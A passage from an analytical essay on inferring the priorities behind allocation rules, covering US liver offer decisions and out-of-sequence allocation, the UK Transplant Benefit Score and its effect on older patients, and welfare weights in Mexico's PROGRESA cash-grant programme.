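T is a list of 20 criteria, such as the donor's age, the amount of fat in the liver, whether the donor is local and the patient's MELD score. A neural network computes a separate set of weights ρ(X) for each patient from the patient's characteristics, and a penalty during training discourages very different weights for similar patients. For any one patient, the result is an ordinary additive score that a clinician can read.

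The team tested the model on ten centres that had each accepted more than 1,000 offers. Given a random accepted offer and a random declined one, iTransplant assigns the accepted offer the higher probability about 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a logistic model that uses the same weights for all patients. A neural network with no readable weights did no better than iTransplant. Two simpler methods beat iTransplant on a measure of how accurate the probabilities themselves are, so it is better at ranking offers than at estimating the exact probability of each.

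At one centre, older donors, hepatitis and fatty livers made acceptance less likely, and local donors made it more likely. These preferences varied between patients. Surgeons were more willing to accept livers from elsewhere in the region for one group, in which 62.1% of patients had liver cancer and a MELD score below 20. Qin and colleagues point out that such patients tolerate livers that have spent longer on ice. A model with one set of weights for all patients would have missed this difference.

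They then trained separate models on two centres, A and B, and applied both to A's patients. The average predicted acceptance rates differed by only half a percentage point, but the predictions for individual offers differed by 11 points on average. In the most striking case, A had accepted a liver from a 53-year-old donor for a 38-year-old patient with a MELD score of 39. A's model gave the offer a 72% chance of acceptance, and B's gave it 21%. B's model was much more sensitive to the donor's age for this patient.

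The team picked that case because the gap was large. B's model had learned from different patients, and even two models trained on the same centre might disagree somewhat, so some of the 11 points may not reflect a difference in practice. The result still shows that centres with similar acceptance rates can have different priorities.

The model is more informative about donors than about need. Surgeons see many different donors for similar patients, which reveals how much the donor's age matters. But MELD is a characteristic of the patient, and the weight on MELD also depends on the patient. For a patient with a MELD score of 30, a weight of 0.1 contributes 3 points, the same total as a weight of 0.05 plus 1.5 points that the network adds elsewhere. Little besides the penalty and the design of the network determines how much of a patient's higher acceptance rate is attributed to MELD.

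Qin and colleagues also assume that surgeons judge each offer on its own. If a surgeon declines a liver to wait for a better one, iTransplant counts the refusal as a dislike of that liver's features.

### When organs leave the sequence

A third chooser, the OPO, can override the ranking. Under the official definition in HRSA's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*, an organ is allocated out of sequence when someone offers, accepts or transplants it in a way that departs from the match run and is inconsistent with OPTN policy. OPOs often do this through an open offer, which lets a hospital choose the patient, as Ashlagi and Roth describe in *Out of Sequence Offers*. They usually do it to save time, because an organ deteriorates while one hospital after another considers it.

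*Evolution of out-of-sequence liver allocation, 2019-2024* (Henson, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of livers allocated out of sequence rose from 5% in 2019 to 18% in 2024. The share ranged from 2% to 39% across OPOs and from 0% to 55% across transplant centres. Sidian Lin and colleagues identified 3,644 donors whose livers were allocated out of sequence between 2022 and 2024, according to conference results reported in ConsultantLive's *Allocation Out of Sequence in Liver Transplantation Introduces Systematic Disparities in Access*. Eleven centres accounted for more than half of the gains from bypassing other centres.

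Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* puts the figure for all organs at 19% of deceased-donor transplants in 2024 and 15.2% of allocations in June 2025. The OPTN board heard at its April 2026 meeting that early data showed a decline since 2025.

It is uncertain whether allocating organs out of sequence saves them. HRSA points out that the number of unused organs has risen along with the practice, but a growing supply of poorer organs could cause both. Henson and colleagues found no correlation between an OPO's use of the practice and the number of organs it placed per donor. Kidneys allow a sharper comparison because the two from one donor are usually of similar quality. *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* counted 4,595 out-of-sequence kidney transplants in 2024. In more than a third of them, the donor's other kidney had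 already gone to a patient in sequence, so poor donor quality is an unlikely explanation for many of those.

US rules leave little room for offering organs out of sequence. According to HRSA, a transplant centre may redirect an organ that would otherwise be wasted, but this exception does not let OPOs make offers out of sequence. HRSA also ordered the OPTN to pause related work on continuous distribution until the OPTN had dealt with the problem (HRSA, *A Year in Review*). A planned regulation would let the health secretary directly enforce certain OPTN policies for the first time (HRSA).

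The OPTN is also developing an expedited pathway for kidneys that are hard to place. The official out-of-sequence rates may then fall partly because some placements that now count as out of sequence will follow an approved procedure.

### A change in priorities that never happened

A rise in out-of-sequence transplants can look like a change in the ranking's priorities. Suppose the match run always puts one patient above another whose MELD score is ten points lower, and hospitals accept every offer. If 5% of livers go to the second patient out of sequence, the logistic choice model gives a difference in reward of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, which is 0.29 per MELD point. At 18%, the difference is 1.52, or 0.15 per point. The weight on need would seem to have nearly halved between 2019 and 2024, although the ranking had not changed.

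Real bypasses do not always favour the less needy patient, so the true distortion could be smaller or could affect other features. Rosenthal (2025), in *Organ Transplant System 'in Chaos' as Waiting Lists Are Ignored*, reported that white and Asian patients and college graduates received a disproportionate share of organs when OPOs ignored the lists. A model of recipients that included education could therefore show a preference for graduates that is not in any allocation rule. This preference might reflect which hospitals received open offers, which patients those hospitals chose, or both.

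Bypasses are a modest problem for the two liver studies. LORI used data from 2019, when about one liver in 20 was allocated out of sequence, and ICB's record ended in 2020. Refusals probably distorted both studies more than bypasses did. Bypasses would matter much more if the analysis were repeated on livers from 2024.

Separating the choosers requires a different record for each. Match runs show the ranking's priorities, as they did for lungs in 2018. Offers and refusals show the hospitals' decisions, but treating each refusal as a separate judgement would count some decisions many times. Ashlagi and Roth cite research in which 69% of kidney refusals in 2022–2023 came from a centre declining for several of its patients at once. The codes that OPOs enter when they skip a patient identify most bypasses, but the reasons are harder to recover. *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and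 targeted kidney utilization decisions* reports that, for kidneys, the OPTN does not track whether a departure from the sequence was clinically necessary or discretionary.

Ashlagi and Roth report that open offers leave no record if no hospital accepts them, so an analyst can see which hospitals accepted but not which had the same chance and declined. An OPTN working group has now drawn up a standard definition of an offer that requires electronic documentation, whether or not a transplant follows. Once in use, it would let researchers estimate the priorities of OPOs and hospitals from the choices each faced.

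## UK livers since 2018: a stated aim, a formula and its results

Since March 2018, the UK has ranked most adults waiting for a liver by expected benefit. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs organ allocation, publishes the scheme's aim, the structure of its formula and regular reports on its results. Critics have found that the formula ranks many older patients above younger ones who are seriously ill, an effect that is not part of the stated aim.

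### From an aim to a score

The scheme began with a working group in November 2013, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's policy *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). The group had to find the system that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from registration. A year later, it recommended ranking patients by benefit.

Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe how the scheme's developers tested the options in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. The developers used registry data to build one model of survival on the waiting list, M1, and another of survival after a transplant, M2. They then simulated which patients in a separate set would have received livers if ranked by M1 alone (need), M2 alone or both together. They compared deaths on the list and total years of life, and chose the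 combination, which became the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS). They therefore used benefit as a means of improving those two totals, and might have chosen need if the simulations had come out differently.

For each patient and each liver, the score is the patient's expected survival with that liver, which NHSBT calls "utility", minus their expected survival without a transplant, which it calls "need". A patient in greater need therefore has a smaller number for need. The calculation uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, blood results and any tumours. It also uses six about the donor, so a patient's position on the list can change from one liver to the next.

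Each model produces a survival curve, S(t), which gives the probability that the patient is still alive after t years. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* mentions "parameter estimates and baseline survivor functions", which are the two parts of a Cox model, the method Hüyük and colleagues later borrowed for US livers:

S(t) = S₀(t)^exp(β · x)

S₀ is the curve for a reference patient, x is the list of characteristics and β is the list of estimated weights. If the reference patient has an 80% chance of surviving two years, a patient with twice the death rate has a chance of 0.8², or 64%.

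The area under a survival curve up to year five is the number of years the patient can expect to live within that period. The TBS is the area between the two curves. The charity British Liver Trust describes the score slightly differently, as the difference between the chances of being alive in five years with and without a transplant. That would be a cruder measure, because without a transplant, someone certain to die in six months and someone certain to die in four years both have no chance of reaching year five, even though the first would die 3.5 years sooner. The policy's wording, "expected survival", matches the area definition.

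### What a five-year horizon leaves out

Consider two hypothetical patients with identical blood results, aged 30 and 65. Suppose that their yearly death rates are 0.20 and 0.35 without a transplant, and 0.02 and 0.06 with one, and that these rates stay constant. With a constant rate *h*, the expected number of years lived within a horizon of *H* years is (1 − e^(−*hH*)) / *h*. For five years, this gives:

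| | Age 30 | Age 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years with a transplant | 4.76 | 4.32 |
| Expected years without a transplant | 3.16 | 2.36 |
| Score (difference) | 1.60 | 1.96 |

The older patient ranks first. Greater age takes 0.44 years off survival with a transplant but 0.80 years off survival without one, so it raises the measured benefit. Over longer periods, the order changes:

| Horizon | Gain at age 30 (years) | Gain at age 65 (years) |
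|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.60 | 1.96 |
| 10 years | 4.74 | 4.75 |
| 20 years | 11.58 | 8.79 |

The five-year score includes only 14% of what the younger patient gains over 20 years, compared with 22% for the older patient. Their gains are almost equal over ten years, but over 20 the younger patient gains nearly three years more. In reality, death rates rise with age, which would probably widen that difference.

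A short horizon also makes a benefit score behave more like a need score. If every patient were certain to live five years after a transplant, the TBS would equal five years minus expected survival without one, and the ranking would depend on need alone. UK patients come fairly close to this. The British Liver Trust says that everyone on the list is expected to live at least five years after a transplant, and that doctors find it hard to predict how long someone will live after surgery. If M2 gives similar forecasts for most patients as a result, M1 largely determines the order.

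### Where the score applies

The TBS ranks patients within only one part of a strict priority order. Super-urgent patients come first, followed by several other groups, including children with a rare liver cancer and people who need more than one organ. The score then ranks the remaining adults who have chronic liver disease or the most common liver cancer and who weigh within 20 kg of the donor. If the donor has blood type O, patients with type A come last, whatever their scores.

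A lottery then allocates some livers without using the score. A computer gives each liver that reaches this stage a 10% chance of being offered to a separate list for "variant syndromes", meaning other conditions that justify a transplant, such as unbearable itching. That list ranks patients by waiting time. The 10% matches these patients' share of registrations, so it reflects a decision about how to divide livers between groups and does not depend on anyone's expected survival.

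The TBS covers livers from donors who died after a brain injury (DBD livers). NHSBT offers livers from donors who died after their heart stopped (DCD livers) to transplant centres, which choose the patient.

In the first 90 months, UK surgeons performed 6,623 transplants from deceased donors. Centres transplanted 2,389 livers into patients the TBS list had named, about 36% of the total, although the 2,389 excludes the first wave of COVID-19. Refusals account for some of the rest. NHSBT made at least 11 offers to each of 69 patients, and 34 to one of them. An analyst who studied only recipients would be fitting a single set of priorities to results that came from a benefit score, a lottery, a queue and the decisions of seven centres.

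### Deaths, survival and who receives livers

Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years and that survival from listing improved. Survival after a transplant did not get worse. These results match the working group's two aims. But the scheme also replaced regional sharing with national sharing for most of these livers, so comparing the years before and after 2018 cannot show how much of the improvement came from the score.

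The longer record is less clear. In the ninety-month review, the share of adults who died or became too sick for a transplant within a year of joining the list was 10% to 11% in the years before the scheme and 6% to 12% afterwards. The two-year share was 12% to 14% before and 9% to 14% afterwards. At least one group of patients since 2018 has therefore fared no better than earlier patients, although the pandemic disrupted transplants for part of this period. One-year survival after a transplant did not change significantly for either type of liver.

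The mix of people joining the list barely changed. Chronic liver disease accounted for 71% of adult non-emergency registrations in both 2017/18 and 2024/25, while liver cancer fell from 20% to 17% and variant syndromes rose from 9% to 10%. The median age at registration was 55 before the scheme and has stayed between 54 and 56 since.

The mix of age groups and diseases among DBD transplant recipients did change across the years by more than chance would explain (p = 0.00066 for age group and p = 0.00098 for disease). The median age at registration was stable, so the change in recipients' ages probably arose after patients joined the list. The p-values do not show how large the change was or whether it favoured older patients.

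Recipients' ages also changed for DCD livers (p = 0.039), for which the TBS does not rank patients. This may be because centres use these livers to help patients whom the score ranks low. PSC Support, a charity for people with the bile duct disease primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), reports that doctors have done this for some of its members. If the practice is common, the age effect across all livers combined will be weaker than the one the score produces.

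### The dispute over age

Seven patient organisations argued in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (April 2025) that the five-year horizon underestimates the benefit to younger people. They said this horizon was chosen because longer-term data were lacking when the scheme began. They asked NHSBT to review the weight on age and give more emphasis to years gained after the fifth.

They relied on a 2024 analysis by Attia, Webb and colleagues, *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*. Attia and colleagues modelled how the algorithm would rank patients, using ages and blood results from people assessed at the Edinburgh transplant unit between 2002 and 2023, and measured severity with UKELD, a British counterpart of MELD. They found that the predicted benefit for older patients, even those too well to qualify for the list, was greater than for many younger patients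 with UKELD scores above 60, which indicate very severe disease. They also reported that allocation had shifted from younger to older recipients under the scheme, and that death rates had become more equal across ages.

This result depends on the survival models as well as the five-year horizon. An older patient can score higher than a younger one with the same disease only if M1 predicts that age shortens life on the waiting list by more than M2 predicts it shortens life after a transplant. The five-year limit then leaves out the later years in which the younger patient would catch up. If age had no effect on predicted survival without a transplant and only shortened survival after one, the younger patient would score at least as high, however short the horizon.

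M1 may be accurate here. If two people have the same blood results, the older one could well die sooner, and giving that person the first liver might prevent a death. In the example, the 30-year-old has an 82% chance of surviving another year without a transplant, and the 65-year-old has a 70% chance. If the younger patient survives and receives a later liver, most of the 11.58 years are delayed rather than lost. A longer horizon would therefore not necessarily save more years of life, because the score compares having this liver with never having one.

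Waiting also harms patients in ways the TBS does not count. One patient, who received a transplant at 39, told the charities about waiting more than three years and becoming too ill to work by the second year. Another, who received one at 27, had planned suicide while on the list. The charities want the scheme to include quality of life, though they acknowledge that it is hard to compare across diseases.

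Allen and colleagues defend the scheme by citing its effects on deaths and survival, and write that monitoring includes investigating signs that it disadvantages some patients. Total deaths can fall while younger patients wait longer, so their results can be correct without settling the age question.

The scheme's statisticians have also changed the formula. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) describes how they investigated the registration year in the baseline model after an attempt to update the formula's estimates gave some unexpected results. NHSBT's liver advisory group agreed to replace the earliest year with the latest group, 2013–2016. Even a change that scales everyone's death rate equally can alter the ranking. If the death rate on the list were a quarter as high for both patients in the example, the younger would score 0.33 and the older 0.27, so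 the younger would come first.

NHSBT introduced updated estimates in October 2022. In May 2023, after committee discussion, it set the weight on being a hospital inpatient to zero for patients without cancer, although inpatient status was a statistically significant predictor. The score has therefore included at least one deliberate departure from the best statistical fit. NHSBT was also concerned that liver cancer patients were receiving so few offers, and the charities describe a later adjustment as an attempt to correct an unintended consequence for these patients.

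### The 2025 review

In March 2025, the British Liver Trust invited patients to contribute to a formal review of whether to keep the scheme (*Your voice matters*, 2025). A draft of the review recommended substantial changes, which PSC Support discussed in a response dated 29 September 2025 (*NLOS*).

The draft proposed a score based on need that would include quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD. Age would no longer enter as an "unadjusted variable", which leaves room for using it in an adjusted form. Patients with certain diagnoses would receive standard exception points, and those with cancer or variant syndromes would join the same system as everyone else. Patients could appeal against their priority, and a public tool would calculate scores.

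If NHSBT adopts these proposals, the UK will move from ranking by benefit to ranking mainly by need, which the current scheme's developers simulated and rejected before 2018. Allocation could change less in practice than in principle, because the five-year score already depends heavily on need. Exception points could also create new distortions, as they did for US cancer patients.

Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, reported in December that the committee had finished its review and that Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the age analysis with Attia, and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. The allocation policy that took effect on 3 October 2025 still used the TBS, with age among its inputs. PSC Support warned that NHSBT had left some agreed changes unimplemented for more than five years, and asked it to complete them before or alongside the redesign.

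### Telling a value from a modelling artefact

An analyst who saw only the choice between the 30-year-old and the 65-year-old could reach several conclusions. In a 20-year forecast, the older patient would live 2.05 fewer years without a transplant but gain 2.78 fewer years from one. If the score adds weighted need and benefit, choosing the older patient implies that a day of need counts for more than about 1.4 days of benefit. With five-year forecasts, benefit alone explains the choice. An analyst who includes age and 20-year benefit but leaves out need would infer a preference for older patients.

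NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* states that the scheme should increase the years of life gained from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list. Someone who read only these aims could reasonably, but wrongly, expect the first to favour younger patients, who usually have more years to gain.

Recalculating the score over ten and 20 years would show how much of the age effect comes from the five-year horizon. If older patients lost their advantage, as in the example, the horizon could explain it without a preference for older patients. The reason for choosing five years would still matter. The charities attribute the choice to a lack of data, which would point to a modelling limit. Minutes showing that the working group considered later years less valuable would instead point to a value judgement.

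Researchers could also compare M1's predictions with actual deaths on the waiting list in each age group. If older patients died as soon as M1 predicted, their higher ranking would result from a real difference in risk and the decision to count five years. If they lived longer than predicted, their higher ranking would be at least partly an error. The comparison would need to correct for patients who left the list because they received a transplant, as Goudsmit and colleagues did.

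NHSBT's response to the criticism is further evidence, though open to interpretation. The review proposed to stop using age as an unadjusted variable, which suggests that its members did not regard the age effect as a goal. But age was still in the policy 17 months after Attia and colleagues published their analysis, whereas NHSBT removed inpatient status about seven months after updating the estimates. The delay could mean that NHSBT was willing to accept the age effect for a time, or that removing age requires rebuilding the score.

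DCD livers offer a comparison because centres can choose who receives them without following the TBS. If centres gave these livers to younger patients than the score would have picked, their doctors might not share the priority the score gives to age. However, according to the policy, DCD livers carry about twice the risk of graft failure, and doctors may avoid giving them to patients less able to withstand a failed transplant. Researchers would need to adjust for that risk before treating a difference in recipients' ages as evidence of doctors' priorities.

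## Mexico's PROGRESA: separating who gains more from who is favoured

The UK liver score ranks patients by a published estimate of what each would gain, so critics could trace the high ranking of older patients to particular forecasts. Most allocation rules contain no such estimate. When a rule puts a group first, its members may gain more from the resource, or the rule may give more weight to their gains. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, proposed a way to tell these explanations apart and applied it to PROGRESA, a programme that began paying cash grants to poor Mexican households in 1997. Indigenous households ranked well above similar non-indigenous households, but they also gained more from the grants. After accounting for those gains, they found that the ranking implied slightly less weight on indigenous households' welfare than on that of others,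 although this result depends on how one measures a gain.

### A weight multiplied by a gain

In the model, the value of giving a household a grant is:

value = *w* × (*b*₁ × gain₁ + *b*₂ × gain₂ + … + *a*)

The welfare weight, *w*, depends on the household's characteristics and sets how much a given gain counts. Each gain is the grant's effect on one outcome, such as consumption or child health, and each *b* is the importance of that outcome. The constant *a* is the value of providing the grant regardless of its measured effects.

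Suppose there is only one outcome, *a* is zero, and a programme ranks a farming household above a town household. If both would gain 10 units, the farming household must have the larger welfare weight. If the farming household would gain 20 units and the town household 10, the ranking shows only that the farming household's weight is more than half the town household's. The two weights could be equal, or the farming household's could be 40% lower.

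The additive scores for lungs and livers give points for need even when the organ would add little to the patient's life. In this model, apart from the constant *a*, a higher weight on needy people only makes their gains count for more.

### Estimating the gains, then the weights

The first step is to estimate how much each household would gain. The Mexican government introduced PROGRESA in stages and chose at random which villages went first. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 joined in summer 1998 and 186 in 2000, so differences between the two groups in late 1999 show what the grants did. For each outcome, Björkegren and colleagues fitted a regression in which the effect of the grant varies with the household's characteristics, *x*:

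outcome = θ₀ + θ₁ · *x* + (θ₂ + θ₃ · *x*) × *T* + error

*T* is 1 for households in villages that had joined and 0 for the others. The expression in brackets is the household's predicted gain.

The team studied three outcomes: the logarithm of consumption per person, sick days per child aged five or under, and missed school days per child aged 6 to 16. On average, the grants raised log consumption by 0.149 (standard error 0.015), or about 16%. They reduced sick days by 0.165 per child (0.051) and missed school days by only 0.005 (0.028). The gains varied widely between households.

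In the second step, the team fitted a rank-ordered logit to the programme's ranking of 7,767 households, all with at least one child in each age group. This was the model Stewart and colleagues used for lungs, with the value of the grant in place of the candidate's score. About 14% of these households were ineligible for grants, so their gains were extrapolated, but leaving them out gave similar results.

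Each characteristic multiplies *w* by a fixed factor, and the team reports the logarithm of that factor. A log weight of zero leaves the household's weight unchanged, and a negative one lowers it. The team sets *a* to 1, so each *b* is relative to the value of the grant itself. The error ranges come from repeating both steps with randomly varied emphasis on each household, so they include uncertainty about the gains.

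### When the ranking can separate the two

If *w* could depend on every characteristic that predicts gains, it could explain the whole ranking without the gains. The method therefore needs a characteristic that predicts gains but does not affect *w*, a condition economists call an exclusion restriction. Two households that differ only in that characteristic have the same welfare weight, so a difference in their ranks shows how much gains count. Björkegren and colleagues used the detailed age and sex make-up of the household, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. They thought policymakers were unlikely to value a child's welfare differently because of it.

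Gains must also differ between households, and gains on different outcomes must not rise and fall together. If the households whose consumption rose most also always had the largest fall in sick days, nobody could tell from the ranking which outcome mattered.

The exclusion restriction is questionable for PROGRESA because of how officials built the poverty score. They first classified households as poor or not by income per person, then used a statistical model to approximate that classification from characteristics including household structure, language, occupation and housing. A household's make-up could therefore raise its rank because it signalled poverty, whatever the household stood to gain. Including income and household size in *w* deals with part of this problem. But Björkegren and colleagues warn that if an excluded characteristic signals need that the other variables miss, analysts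 can misread concern for need as a weight on gains.

Officials' description of the score doesn't mention any forecast of who would gain most from a grant. The estimated weights therefore describe the values someone would need to hold to choose this ranking if they knew the gains.

### The result for indigenous households

When the model leaves out how much each household gains from the programme, being indigenous multiplies a household's score by 1.83 (log weight 0.606, 95% interval 0.581 to 0.634). The team's summary, VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), describes indigenous households as ranking about 60% higher, but that figure refers to the model's score, not to places on the list. When the model includes gains, the log weight falls to −0.174 (−0.225 to −0.042), so being indigenous multiplies a household's welfare weight by 0.84.

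A hypothetical pair shows how a household can rank higher with a lower weight. Suppose two households are alike except that one is indigenous, and a grant would raise log consumption by 0.25 for the indigenous household and 0.05 for the other. The estimated weight on log consumption is 6.07. Leaving out health and schooling, which contribute little, the values are:

indigenous: 0.84 × (6.07 × 0.25 + 1) = 2.12

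other: 6.07 × 0.05 + 1 = 1.30

The indigenous household comes first because its gain is much larger. If both households gained 0.05, its value would be 1.10 and it would come second. It would need to gain about 0.09 to tie.

Including gains changed the other log weights much less. The weight on log income went from −0.237 to −0.190, and the weight on each additional household member from 0.116 to 0.104. The ranking still implied a preference for poorer, larger and less educated households.

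The intervals may be too narrow. The government randomised whole villages, but the procedure the team describes varies the emphasis on individual households rather than whole villages. Neighbours share a harvest and local prices, so 506 villages provide less information about gains than thousands of independent households would. This matters most for characteristics that cluster by village, as indigenous status probably does.

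Sharing between households is another source of uncertainty. Earlier research found that PROGRESA households passed some of the benefit to neighbours through gifts and loans, but the experiment can only show the average effect. If indigenous households shared more than others, a grant to them did more good than the model includes, and their implied welfare weight should be even lower.

### Percentages or pesos

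An earlier version of the study, *(Machine) Learning what Policymakers Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2021), reached the opposite conclusion. It estimated that indigenous households gained less than others and that the programme gave them a higher welfare weight, although that weight (0.116, standard error 0.099) was not clearly different from zero.

The earlier version differed from the published one in covering 13,438 households, including many without young children, and in adding the effects of characteristics together instead of multiplying them. It also estimated gains with a causal forest, a machine learning method that repeatedly splits the sample where effects differ. Indigenous status had an importance of 0.0 in the forest for all three outcomes, whereas in the published version's regression it significantly changed the effect on consumption. But the published version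 also reports similar results with a causal forest, so the choice of estimator is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A more likely cause is the switch from pesos to logarithms. A household that spends 250 pesos per person and gains 10% gains more in pesos than one that spends 100 and gains 20% (25 pesos against 20), but less in logarithms (0.10 against 0.18). When Björkegren and colleagues measured consumption in pesos in the published version, the indigenous welfare weight became positive again, though it was smaller relative to the other weights than the ranking alone would suggest.

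Measuring gain by the logarithm of spending makes an extra peso count 2.5 times as much for someone who spends 100 pesos as for someone who spends 250, so the measure already includes some priority for need. If gain were measured in pesos, the same priority would appear as favour towards the poorer household. Björkegren and colleagues defend logarithms by citing research on self-reported wellbeing in Mexico. That defence is reasonable if the aim is to measure how much better off people feel.

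The sign of the indigenous welfare weight also depends on how much consumption counts. In the hypothetical pair, lowering the weight on log consumption from 6.07 to 1 reduces the values before the welfare weight to 1.25 for the indigenous household and 1.05 for the other. To reproduce the 1.83 ratio from the ranking, the indigenous household's welfare weight would then have to be 1.54 times the other's, compared with 0.95 times at the original consumption weight. When Björkegren and colleagues fixed the outcome weights at low values instead of estimating them, the indigenous weight also became positive, though in most cases it was still smaller than in the ranking alone. The estimated consumption weight depends on the exclusion restriction, so doubts about that restriction also weaken the finding about indigenous households.

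The weight was also positive when the analysis used only each household's eligibility instead of its exact rank, though the interval nearly included zero. The published analyses support the claim that the ranking overstates how much PROGRESA favoured indigenous households, but they give much weaker support to the claim that it disfavoured them.

### Consumption, health and schooling

Households choose how to spend a grant, so a positive weight *b* on an outcome means that the policy values that outcome more than the household does. A household that already divides its money as it thinks best would gain almost nothing, in its own view, from moving a peso from savings to food. If the policy shared the household's values, the constant *a* would capture what the extra money was worth, and *b* would be zero for each outcome that the household chooses.

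The weight on log consumption was 6.07 (4.04 to 7.19). Björkegren and colleagues strongly rejected the hypothesis that the policy deferred to households on all three outcomes (p = 4 × 10⁻¹³), and they call this paternalism. According to VoxDev, the programme's designers might have worried that parents were spending too little on their children. However, the test is valid only if the exclusion restriction holds. If the excluded characteristics are signs of poverty, the consumption weight could instead reflect concern for poor households.

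The other weights were estimated imprecisely, at −0.05 (−0.52 to 0.56) for a sick day and −0.48 (−1.33 to −0.03) for a missed school day. The article states that both intervals include zero, but the schooling interval in its table ends just below zero. On these estimates, one missed school day per child offsets about 8% of consumption. With the consumption weight held fixed, the schooling interval gives a range from under 1% to about 25%.

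Health and schooling together account for less than 1% of the average value of a grant in the model. This does not mean that the policy gave them little weight, because the grants hardly changed school attendance, and even a large weight on it would have added little to the total.

### A later score and a survey

In 2003, the government revised the poverty score to give older and smaller households more priority. Björkegren and colleagues applied the new score to the same households and estimated the weights it implied. In 2023, they also surveyed 429 Mexican residents, who made a series of choices between giving money to one household or another as the amounts varied. The amounts at which a respondent switched households show how much more weight they gave one than the other. The table gives log welfare weights with 95% intervals.

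| | Original score, implied | 2003 score, implied | Residents, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | −0.174 (−0.225 to −0.042) | 0.062 (0.005 to 0.196) | 0.065 (0.057 to 0.072) |
| Income (log) | −0.190 (−0.234 to −0.138) | −0.072 (−0.109 to −0.039) | −0.071 (−0.270 to 0.129) |
| Each household member | 0.104 (0.082 to 0.118) | 0.086 (0.075 to 0.096) | 0.015 (−0.018 to 0.048) |
| Each year of the head's age | −0.016 (−0.021 to −0.010) | −0.001 (−0.004 to 0.002) | 0.004 (0.002 to 0.005) |
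| Head finished middle school | −0.727 (−0.944 to −0.502) | −0.416 (−0.580 to −0.300) | −0.065 (−0.099 to −0.030) |

The weight on indigenous households changed sign between the two scores. This change is probably more reliable than either estimate alone, because both use the same estimated gains. If the regression overstated how much indigenous households gained, both weights would be too low, and part of the error would cancel in the comparison.

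Björkegren and colleagues describe the residents' priorities as similar to the original policy's, apart from the residents' preference for indigenous households. The two sets of weights run in the same direction on income, household size and education, but the residents' weight on education is less than a tenth of the policy's, and the intervals for household size don't overlap.

On income, the residents' estimate is almost identical to that of the 2003 score, but this is weak evidence that they agree, because the residents' interval also includes the original score's weight. The interval runs from a 17% fall in a household's welfare weight to a 9% rise when its income doubles. With an interval this wide, the survey would probably have failed to detect a difference from either score even if residents disagreed with both.

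In a more extreme example from the 2021 version of the study, the estimated value of preventing one child's sick day was 400 pesos (standard error 328) based on a survey of 315 residents, but 12 pesos (351) based on the policy. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −550 to 1,330 pesos, at a time when average monthly consumption was about 178 pesos per person. The estimates are therefore consistent with no difference, but also with a very large one. To show agreement, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a difference matters and then collect enough answers to rule it out.

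The team rescaled residents' outcome weights from the 2023 survey to match the average size of the policy's, so only the ratios between outcomes are comparable. Relative to consumption, residents' weight on a school day was about three times the policy's. In a simulation, a ranking based on residents' priorities raised average consumption by about 1.4% compared with the actual policy and slightly reduced both sick days and missed school days.

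### Estimating what patients gain

Organ allocation rarely has a random rollout like PROGRESA's. A comparable trial would give organs to some patients by lottery and withhold them from others. The UK's lottery for livers creates some random variation, since a patient at the top of the main list has a 10% chance of missing any given liver. But that patient is still near the top when the next liver arrives, so a comparison would mostly measure the effect of a short delay.

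Without randomisation, an error in the estimated gains biases the welfare weights. When the constant *a* is zero, the ranking depends on the weight multiplied by the gain, so if a survival model overstates one group's gain by 20%, that group's implied weight will be about 17% too low. This would look much like PROGRESA's apparent disfavour towards indigenous households. For US livers, Hüyük and colleagues used benefit estimates from forecasts without any random variation, so their results could have the same kind of error.

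*Choices and Outcomes in Assignment Mechanisms* (Agarwal, Hodgson and Somaini, 2025) uses chance differences in US kidney offers as a substitute for randomisation. The team studied patients who joined the waiting list between 2000 and 2010 and followed them until February 2020. Two patients with the same priority can receive different offers because different kidneys happen to become available. Comparing their survival shows the effect of a transplant only for patients whose treatment depended on such an offer. To estimate the effect for a wider group, the team used changes in kidney scarcity, after allowing for place and time. Scarcity affects whether patients accept a particular kidney, and the team assumed that it has no other effect on their survival.

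Agarwal and colleagues measured benefit as the difference in median survival with and without a transplant. Actual recipients gained an average of 9.29 years, compared with 7.54 if the kidneys had gone to patients at random and 8.05 if patients had taken kidneys in priority order without being able to refuse. Recipients also tended to gain more than other patients for reasons that were not in the data. They conclude that earlier estimates, which compared patients using recorded characteristics alone, were biased.

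The best possible assignment would have produced an average gain of 14.08 years, mostly by giving kidneys to healthier patients who would have lived longer even without a transplant. Need and benefit therefore conflicted strongly for kidneys, whereas Goudsmit and colleagues found that the neediest liver patients usually gained the most over five years. The difference may come partly from the kidney study's longer horizon and partly from dialysis, which can keep kidney patients alive while they wait. Agarwal and colleagues did not infer welfare weights, but their estimates could supply the first step of the PROGRESA method.

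Chandra and Staiger's *Identifying Provider Prejudice in Healthcare* tests whether doctors favour some heart attack patients over others by comparing patients who were equally likely to receive treatment. If doctors withheld treatment from a group out of prejudice, its treated members should gain more than other treated patients, because doctors would treat them only when the expected benefit was higher. Women and Black patients received less treatment but also gained slightly less from it, so the data did not support prejudice as the explanation. The smaller gains may themselves reflect unequal care; for example, these patients may have sought help later. The comparison also relies on observational data, which could misstate the gains.

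Bhattacharya (2012), in *Evaluating Treatment Protocols using Data Combination*, used a randomised trial to address that weakness. The US Coronary Artery Surgery Study included both a trial and a record of patients whose doctors chose their treatment. A trial can reveal how untreated patients would have fared with surgery. In a hypothetical example, 80% of all patients would survive with surgery according to the trial. If doctors operate on 40% of patients and 86% of those survive, the share of the others who would have survived surgery is:

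(0.80 − 0.40 × 0.86) / 0.60 = 0.76

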